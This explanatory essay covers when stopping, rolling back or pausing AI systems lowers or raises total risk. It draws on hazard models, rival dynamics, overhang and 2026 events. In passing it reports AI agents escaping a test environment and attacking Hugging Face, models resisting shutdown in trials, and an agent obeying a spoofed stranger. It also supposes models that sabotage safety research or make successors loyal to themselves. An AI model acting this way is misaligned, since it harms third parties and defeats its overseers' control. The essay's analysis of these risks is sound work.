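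Ordinary software shows more clearly that old versions can be dangerous. In 2024 the security researcher Alon Leviev showed how to force a fully updated Windows computer back to older components, which reopened security holes that Microsoft had already fixed. The equivalent for a language model would be a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) that works again after a rollback. This seems likely when the fix was trained into the newer model, and less likely when it is in a separate filter, which the company can leave running.

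Whether to roll back then depends partly on how long a proper repair would take. Suppose the faulty new version causes $a$ harmful incidents a day, the old version causes $b$, and the switch itself causes $s$. If $a$ is larger than $b$, rolling back does less harm in total when the repair would take longer than

$$t = \frac{s}{a-b}.$$

If the new version causes 10 incidents a day, the old one causes 4 a day, and the switch itself causes 12 in total, rolling back reaches its break-even point after two days. Total incidents are higher before then and lower afterwards, which is a small inverse response. If the old version is more dangerous, rolling back never breaks even. For the sycophantic update, $s$ and $b$ were probably both small, which would put the break-even point very early.

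A company could also drive people to less protected systems by withdrawing a model. Evidence from Italy shows that people look for substitutes and ways around a block, but not that they end up using more dangerous systems. Most may switch to a rival's product with similar safeguards. The worry is that a small group with bad intentions would move to a model that anyone can download and strip of its protections. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens after a withdrawal.

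But stopping a system promptly can also prevent harm, which is easy to overlook because the harm never happens. Boeing's 737 MAX planes kept flying after their first crash, in October 2018. An internal analysis by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which a congressional committee published a year later, estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people. Disconnecting early would also have saved Knight most of the money it lost. In both cases, the people in charge needed to know beforehand which method of stopping to use, and then to use it sooner.

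### What an order to stop can do

Regulators can act quickly once they have the legal authority. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and let planes already in the air land as planned. Perez stresses that the planes could fly again only after specified repairs, with no fixed date for their return. Unlike a bare command to switch something off, this kind of order makes repair a condition of restarting.

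An order to cut off some users can cut off everyone if the developer can't tell them apart. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers for whom it had reserved Mythos 5. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the bypass that worried the government. Defenders were plausibly worse off during those weeks, but Perez reports no measurement of this. Anthropic also argued that other public models had comparable abilities and, if so, the order protected people less than its breadth suggests.

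A court or agency that orders a system stopped also has to know who runs it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the open internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. During those days, no court or agency would have known whom to order. Even an order sent to the right party can leave copies of the system running elsewhere, and it can't undo what the system has already done.

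Perez also used two language models to classify reports from a public database of AI incidents, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible in principle but absent, cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority for one, while cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, which a law can require but can't create. These figures suggest that stopping too little is the more common failure, but they can't settle the matter because the database collects harms from AI and would miss most harms from switching it off.

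Existing rules give little guidance on how to stop an AI system safely. Of the 40 AI governance instruments in the survey, only seven contain binding requirements to be able to stop a system. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts a high-risk system "in a safe state", but it rarely gives enough detail to determine what counts as a safe state. By contrast, US workplace law has long provided for dangerous operations to be shut down safely and in an orderly way, because abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the halt was meant to prevent.

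Courts can also block an order to stop if it is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government then issued a second, similar order. An AI developer could challenge a broad order on similar grounds, and the system might keep running while the court decides.

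Making a system easier to stop also makes it easier for the wrong person to stop it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed their display name to match the owner's.

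## When does a pause in frontier development raise total risk?

A company that pauses development usually keeps its existing models in use, and any flaws in them can still do damage. The pause therefore prolongs *state hazard*, the danger that accrues for each month spent with a model of a given capability. It stops *step hazard*, the danger that accrues with each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody knows yet. The distinction comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk".

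A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time in a way that probabilities don't. A hazard of 0.1 a month for a year adds up to 1.2, and a probability can't be 120%. If the cumulative hazard is $H$, the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H},$$

which here is 70%. For small hazards the two numbers are close: 0.01 a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$ and a probability of 11%.

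Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory needs 18 months to get from today's models to a much more capable one. State hazard is 0.02 a month, and the steps along the way carry a total step hazard of 0.30. Then $H$ is $0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66$, and the chance of catastrophe is 48%. If the laboratory takes 30 months over the same steps, step hazard is still 0.30, but state hazard grows to 0.60 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 59%. To break even, the laboratory would have to use the slower pace to cut the hazard by about 27% on average. In this example, slowing down raises the risk if nobody learns anything from it, and the rest of the argument about pauses is mostly about how much people would learn.

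### Is standing still safe?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that standing still isn't safe once a risky technology exists. If the annual risk of catastrophe stays at any fixed level above zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At 0.1% a year, the paper's figure for today, civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. A long future is therefore possible only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. If better technology brings it down, slower progress means more years at the dangerous levels in between. In the paper's example, the world is sent back to 1924. The annual risk might be lower there, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough replays one of them would presumably go wrong.

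They also give an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. If the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough, the hazard rises at first and then falls. In their simulation, it starts to fall about 25 years from now, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

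In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against the idea that a permanent halt would be safe by default, but it applies much less to a one-year pause in AI development.

The result assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up or slows down together. The 2024 paper gives a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a separate schedule that nobody can speed up. The chance of survival is 14% if technology grows as the square root of time, and 26% if it grows more slowly, as the fourth root. If technology grows as time to the power 1.5, survival is impossible. A pause that stops capability research while safety research continues looks a lot like this counterexample.

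The result is also about state hazard. For step hazard, the total danger depends on how the monthly danger changes with speed. If doubling the pace doubles the monthly danger, the total stays the same, because the danger lasts half as long. If it quadruples the monthly danger, the total doubles, so slowing down helps. When all the danger comes from steps, stopping completely is safest.

The strongest version of the argument assumes that governments will balance safety against consumption sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the conclusion, and that they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies.

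### Whose risk, and what does waiting cost?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks a different question: when should people launch superintelligence if they care only about those alive today? He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if they survive its launch, because it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Under these assumptions, launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is below 97%.

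That compares launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while safety improves. With 40 years left on average, about one person in 40 dies each year. Another year's delay is therefore worth it roughly as long as safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points in that year, or somewhat less if catastrophe is likely. For most of the settings Bostrom tries, the best delay is at most a few years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger is soon gone, and very slow progress also favours one because waiting buys so little. (If the danger is extreme and safety hardly improves, the model recommends never launching.)

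Waiting does harm here mainly because people keep dying of age and disease. Someone who cares only about human extinction would leave those deaths out. If the background hazard of extinction is 0.1% a year, they should keep waiting until another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by less than about 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend heavily on whose interests count. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the analysis of how to minimise existential risk for future work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

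Bostrom's account of when safety research works best still applies under other values. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess. Once they have the real system, they can test it, adjust it and use its abilities for further safety work. Bostrom therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. This favours developing the system quickly and pausing just before deployment. Bostrom warns, though, that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

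### The pause condition

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns the trade-off into a formula. In Gan's model the hazard at any time is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is the capability of the best model, and $\dot{F}$ is how fast that capability is rising. $h$ is the state hazard, and $k$ is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects against both hazards. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard for the current model and every later one.

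A pause sets $\dot{F}$ to zero, so only state hazard remains. Suppose a laboratory pauses for $\delta$ months and then carries on exactly as it would have done, at the same pace. Let:

- $w$ be the state hazard per month when the pause starts, after counting the protection already in place.
- $A$ be the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead without a pause.
- $m$ be the protection that each month of the pause adds to $S$.

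While the laboratory waits, hazard starts at $w$ and shrinks as protection builds up. This adds $w(1-e^{-m\delta})/m$. Afterwards, all the remaining hazard is smaller by the factor $e^{-m\delta}$, which saves $A(1-e^{-m\delta})$. The net change is

$$\Delta H = -\frac{1-e^{-m\delta}}{m}\,(mA - w).$$

So the pause lowers total risk only if $mA$ is greater than $w$. Suppose, again for illustration, that a 12-month pause has $A = 1$ and $w = 0.02$.

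| | $m = 0.05$ | $m = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard added during the pause | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Hazard removed afterwards | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| Change in cumulative hazard | −0.27 | +0.11 |
| Chance of catastrophe (63% without a pause) | 52% | 67% |

The break-even value of $m$ is $w/A$, or 0.02, regardless of how long the pause lasts. If $m$ stays constant and a short pause raises total risk, a longer one raises it more. If $m$ is zero, the pause adds $w$ each month, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about stagnation. If $m$ is above zero, even an endless pause adds at most $w/m$, because the danger keeps shrinking.

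The condition doesn't depend on the overall level of danger either. If every hazard were ten times smaller, $w$ and $A$ would both be ten times smaller, and $w/A$ would be unchanged. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% and someone who puts it at 5% can therefore agree on whether a pause would lower it. They need to agree on how large the risk during a month's pause is as a fraction of the remaining danger, and on whether a month of safety research removes a larger fraction.

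### Four ways to slow down

Gan takes the numbers for a larger example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. The project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, suggests four options for US regulation:

1. **A temporary pause** on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. One simple way to enforce it is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
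2. **Compute floors**, such as at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. Publication matters because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, and a company has little reason to do secret-worthy work if it must share the results.
3. **A lag on research models**, so that companies can use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months ago.
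4. **A risk ceiling**, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate.

The project sees the pause as a stopgap until one of the alternatives is ready. It thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best, since a company with a strong safety case could advance quickly. But the ceiling depends on the assessors' judgement and is easier for a government to abuse, so the project would choose either the floors or the lag.

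The project's example covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project supposes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A good risk-ceiling regime cuts that chance to about 40%. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, so Gan allows a delay of at most a year.

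In Gan's version, a 12-month pause at the very start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The laboratory moves its capability-research compute into safety research, which raises safety's share from 5% to 55% and makes safety research progress 2.16 times as fast. The year adds about 2.2 to $S$ and removes 89% of the future hazard. Waiting adds almost no risk because the first model is nearly harmless.

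That changes as models improve. At full speed, the last three months of the 18 contain three quarters of the danger. Gan's formulas give the following figures for pauses that start at different times:

| Pause starts in month | $w$, hazard per month of waiting | $A$, hazard still ahead | Break-even $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.39 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 0.018 | 1.23 | 0.014 |
| 15 | 0.051 | 1.05 | 0.049 |
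| 17 | 0.183 | 0.66 | 0.277 |

With safety research at its usual share of compute, Gan's $m$ is 0.086, and a pause raises total risk if it starts after month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep around, and new knowledge can prevent less future danger. A pause at the start would lower risk even if safety research were about fifty times less productive than $m$ implies. For a pause at month 17 to lower risk, safety research would have to be more than three times more productive.

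Gan and Bostrom make different assumptions about learning, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late. Gan's main scenario holds safety productivity constant. Gan also tries a version in which productivity triples as models improve and half of what is learned early becomes useless for later models. In that version, the best time to pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once. Waiting isn't worthwhile if productivity triples but early knowledge stays useful.

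### What if safety research achieves little?

Gan also compares the four options in a case where safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes. Each option causes a delay of about a year, which requires a lag of 21 months instead of nine. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and the table shows each option's change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Rule | Productivity as assumed | A quarter of that | Safety research achieves nothing |
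|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, freed compute to safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | Development never finishes |

The pause in the top row leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe, compared with 15% in the earlier example, because it starts six weeks later and the laboratory then resumes with its full research share.

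If safety research achieves nothing, the compute floors raise risk because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability. The lag raises risk more because it slows research most when the frontier has been moving fastest, which is near the end, when the models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project favors adding time late in the process because smarter AI could then help with safety, but if that help doesn't come, extra time adds the most risk when it comes late.

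The pauses still lower risk a little in the last column, even though nobody learns anything during them, because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory then passes through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises risk instead, because waiting with a more dangerous model adds more risk than the later speed removes. The result assumes that faster catch-up doesn't make each step more dangerous, an assumption disputed by people who worry about an overhang.

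A risk ceiling, which limits monthly danger, can raise total risk when safety research is weak, because the laboratory then advances slowly for years just under the limit. Whether it does can depend on whether the model assumes that weaker safety research also makes full-speed development more dangerous. If safety research is half as productive as assumed but the chance of catastrophe at full speed stays at 75%, a ceiling set in advance raises that chance to 82%. If the chance at full speed instead rises to 94%, the same ceiling lowers it to 88%.

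None of these numbers was measured. The 75% and 40% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause, with research at its usual share, would produce the 40%. Because the model starts from a judgement that a pause would help a lot, it can't be independent evidence that one would. Other judgements would give a different overall level of danger. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The formula doesn't depend on any of these numbers, but it depends on the laboratory following the rule and on rivals staying in the background.

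### Higher total risk without an inverse response

In Gan's model, monthly hazard falls as soon as a pause begins, because step hazard disappears. State and step hazard are equal in the main scenario, so monthly hazard halves on the first day and then keeps falling as safety knowledge builds up. The model shows how a pause can raise total risk, but it doesn't contain an inverse response, because monthly hazard doesn't rise when the pause begins.

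When a pause does raise total risk here, the harm comes late. Without the pause, the laboratory would soon have reached the most dangerous stage and then left it, since Gan assumes that the danger ends when the period does. The pause makes the world safer for many months, but the most dangerous stage then comes at a time when it would otherwise have been over. A regulator who watched only the monthly figures would therefore see nothing wrong for most of the pause. This is the reverse of the Chernobyl pattern and resembles the brake in the first section, which seems to work early on but ends up doing harm.

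A small change to Gan's model could produce an inverse response. Its state hazard depends on an AI system's capability, not on how much people use it. A pause that sends all computing power to customers raises their share from 45% to 100%. If state hazard grew in proportion to customer use, it would be 2.2 times as high, and the monthly total hazard would rise by about 11% on the first day, even with step hazard gone. Safety work could lower it later. There's no evidence that hazard scales with use this way, and it may well not. A pause would take AI systems off AI research inside the company, a use that particularly worries the AI Futures Project because the systems could sabotage the work or make the next model loyal to themselves.

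### How productive is safety research?

The pause condition depends on $m$, which Gan notes nobody has measured in units of hazard. Researchers can measure whether a method changes a model's behaviour. In the shutdown trials, for example, clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. But nobody knows how much that lowers the chance of catastrophe, or whether the same fix would work on a much more capable system. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes even the behavioural results harder to trust.

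Gan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks safety researchers can get much more done with current models than they could a few years ago. That's plausible, since the same tools have sped up other kinds of AI research. But the benefit depends on the models doing safety work as well as they do other work. The AI Futures Project's worry about sabotage applies here too, because a model that secretly did poor safety research would lower $m$.

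Extra computing power may also improve safety less than one would expect. Gan assumes that half of what a laboratory normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that adding compute has diminishing returns for the other half. Under these assumptions, moving all compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, makes the laboratory learn about safety only 2.74 times as fast. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, so some of the extra research may also speed up capabilities. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute advances capabilities, the pause that moves compute into safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 49 percentage points instead of 55.

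Suppose, as a rough illustration, that safety research during Gan's 12-month pause at the start of development produced only half the expected protection. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 38% instead of 15%. Pausing would still be far better than developing at full speed. But if nobody noticed the shortfall, developers would resume with more than twice the risk they thought they faced.

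## What do rivals do, and what happens before a pause starts and after it ends?

The pause condition describes one laboratory that stops without warning and later resumes as before, with little attention to its rivals. In practice, developers may hear about a pause months ahead and rush to get work done before it starts. Rivals may continue their work during the pause, and computing power may accumulate until it ends.

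### Rushing to beat the deadline

When AI laboratories know a limit is coming, they have a reason to get more done before it starts. A laboratory that planned a big training run for the month after the deadline has to bring it forward or lose it. The incentive is strongest when the limit doesn't apply to existing models, for example if a ban on training stronger models let companies keep the ones they had.

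Rushing before a pause could make the pause less safe. Suppose a pause is due in month 12, but the laboratory hurries so much that by then it has the model it would normally have had in month 15. Based on the hazard figures for pauses at different dates, the state hazard during the pause is then at least 0.051 a month instead of 0.018, because the model is more dangerous. The break-even productivity of safety research rises from 0.014 to about 0.049, so a pause that would have lowered total risk may now raise it.

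China's stock market had a rush of this kind in January 2016. A new rule, called a circuit breaker, halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5% in a day and closed the market if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. After the halt, it fell the remaining 2% in about six minutes. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and after the halt the loss reached 7% in about a minute. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

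A trader who expects the market to close has a reason to sell before everyone else does, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues built a model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit. The Chinese episode fits the model but doesn't prove that the rule caused the crash. China's currency was falling at the time, and the index fell by about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January, when the rule was no longer in force.

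Buyers of AI chips have also rushed to order before restrictions took effect. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter US export controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and $4 billion for 2024. The US tightened the controls in October and then brought forward the date they took effect, which put most of the 2024 deliveries in doubt. In early 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US restricted those.

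Chipmaking machines are a less clear case. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, shortly before Dutch restrictions took full effect. But ASML said many of these sales filled old orders.

So people rush when they expect a limit, though nobody appears to have measured a rush to train AI models. Chips are also easier to stockpile than research, since a company can double a chip order in a day but can't produce good ideas that much faster.

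### Does stopping hand over the lead?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that it couldn't meet the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic believes that it is ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

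Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new condition may also rarely apply. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for a pause.

In September, Amodei called for slower progress after all in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had drastically sped up AI research since the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators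 with employee-like access at every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be developed safely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic voluntarily accepted two small delays. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait from every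 company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, waiting 14 days for each would delay it by only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. The length of the wait affects how fast a lead can grow. In the earlier example of the research loop, if improvements take six months to speed up research, an extra 14 days would lower the lead's maximum growth rate by only about 7%, while an extra 90 days would lower it by about a third.

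Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top" in which other companies copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this example also pulls them into a race to superintelligence. He agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to slow Chinese development and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

The dispute over whether one company should stop alone widened that autumn. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a post against "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says Alexander wants to keep a fallback in which careful companies build the largest lead they can, use it for safety work, and release their system just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan to win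 the race. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the two sides differ less in practice than it seems.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a more limited unilateral pause. One company stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the pause doesn't lead others to stop. This answers much of the worry about handing rivals the lead, because the company loses only the time it spends waiting for them to respond. But Irving admits that it is hard to get a company to promise this, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence of its rivals' intentions.

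### How long can a leader stop?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leading country could stop before a follower caught up. The follower advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$, the follower draws level after

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right).$$

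Copying is fast while the gap is wide but slows as there is less left to copy. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from copying. It closes a sixth of the gap in the first month after the halt, but nearly a third remains after six months, and it needs 12 months to close the whole gap. A rival that relies almost entirely on its own research takes about as long to catch up as the original lead. The top US companies are probably closer to this second case, and Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart.

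A leader that slows down instead of stopping may lose less than expected. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. The leader can therefore stay ahead while using less than 1% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead still shrinks, which leaves less time for a later halt.

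Gan finds an 80% chance of global catastrophe if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause, it falls to 27%. A rival's refusal to join makes little difference in this example, as long as the pause ends before the rival catches up. But the result depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its development, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's AI. With that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the chance to 7%. Without it, the chance is 79%, because the follower does weaker safety work and eventually completes its development too.

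### Pacing together

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development worldwide. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic named missile treaties as a loose model and said that the leading laboratories would all have to take part. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter. The AI Futures Project reports that they urged Washington to support work with other countries on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not yet ask for a slowdown itself. More than 1,300 people had signed the letter by September.

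In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each company chooses its speed at every moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate that neither can change, and if the better model gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both companies race, and safety advances half as fast as the companies can. If both advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 10% a year and they run no risk. Racing together adds 10 percentage points of growth but puts everything at stake, so it is worse for both once the hazard of disaster exceeds 10% a year.

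Each company may still want to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In a dangerous enough race, a company can gain by pausing alone, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. This weakens the claim that rivals always press ahead, but it holds only if they recognise the danger. If companies can hide their best models for a while, pacing is harder to sustain, because one can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

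Countries have a similar problem, which Gan puts into invented numbers. If both countries race, each gets 1.0, and if both pause, each gets 2.5. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts, and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance $q$ of discovery in time satisfies

$$3.2(1-q) + 1.0\,q \le 2.5,$$

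which means that $q$ must be at least 32%.

This becomes harder to achieve the longer a pause lasts. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, even if the gap in capability stays the same. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have less time to find a violation, so they have to monitor more closely, which costs more. The necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months.

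*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, needs much longer than that. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan's dates don't rule this out, because no evidence supports the payoffs they are based on. They also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead over the frozen frontier is decisive. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader reaches the final stage first after the restart, so cheating gains the follower little if only the final stage matters.

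### What happens when a pause ends?

Opponents of a pause predict three kinds of harm. Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on older models. Some AI research would move underground or to countries with looser rules. And when the pause ended, developers would have an overhang of computing power, so capabilities could jump faster than anyone could test them.

The third prediction depends on how much of the lost progress developers could recover. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a laboratory quickly catches up after the pause to where it would have been without it. In the other, it continues at its old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. The truth is probably in between. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and a paused laboratory misses that experience. Developers also can't catch up quickly if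 a government raises the limit in steps instead of ending it suddenly.

How much lead a laboratory loses by pausing alone also depends on whether it can return to its old trend afterward. If it can, it loses little lead but creates a large overhang, whereas if it can't, it loses more lead but the overhang is small. Critics can worry about both lost lead and overhang, but the more they expect of one, the less they should expect of the other.

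Gan considers a case where computing power doubles every six months and safety research achieves nothing. A laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start, then resumes at twice the speed it would have had at the same stage. It is still about 35% faster at the end and finishes only 5.2 months late. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the first model is nearly harmless, while moving faster through the later, more dangerous stages subtracts 0.201. The chance of catastrophe, which is 75% without the pause, falls by 4.7 percentage points. But a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

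In this calculation the overhang lowers risk, which is the opposite of what opponents predict. But the calculation assumes that haste doesn't make each step more dangerous. If doubling the speed instead quadruples the monthly step hazard, then with Gan's other numbers the faster catch-up adds about 0.29 to the step hazard, and the early pause raises the chance of catastrophe by about 2.7 points instead of lowering it. The pause breaks even if doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly step hazard. Faster progress leaves less time for testing, so the danger of each step probably does rise with speed, but there's no evidence on whether it rises that much.

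This matters most if safety research achieves little. If it works as well as Gan assumes, a 12-month pause at the start removes 89% of the later hazard, and even if the step hazard in what remains doubled, the total would still be less than a fifth of the original.

The overhang could also be smaller than Gan assumes. If developers can't train bigger models, investors may put in less money, chipmakers may build fewer factories, and fewer people may enter the field. A full catch-up would require all of these to keep growing during the pause. Computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, or grown about 1.3-fold a year, so the fourfold yearly growth in Gan's example comes mostly from buying more chips. If a laboratory's computing power grew only 1.3-fold during the pause, Gan's formula would give a fall in risk of about 0.3 points instead of 4.7. A smaller overhang reduces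 the danger of a rapid catch-up, but in this model it also removes most of the benefit of an otherwise useless pause.

However, demand for chips might not fall, because companies would still need them to serve customers. A pause that shifts all computing power to serving customers could even increase demand. A limit on only the largest training runs would also allow other research to continue, and its results would add to the overhang.

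### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

There are few historical examples of overhang. Among several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, only the land speed record shows a pause with an outside cause and then faster growth. Progress mostly stopped from 1939 to 1963, at first because of the Second World War. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and once record-breakers could put them in cars, speeds rose rapidly for two years, though they didn't quite return to the old trend. Progress in fibre-optic cables did return to its old trend after a pause, but technical problems within the field caused that pause.

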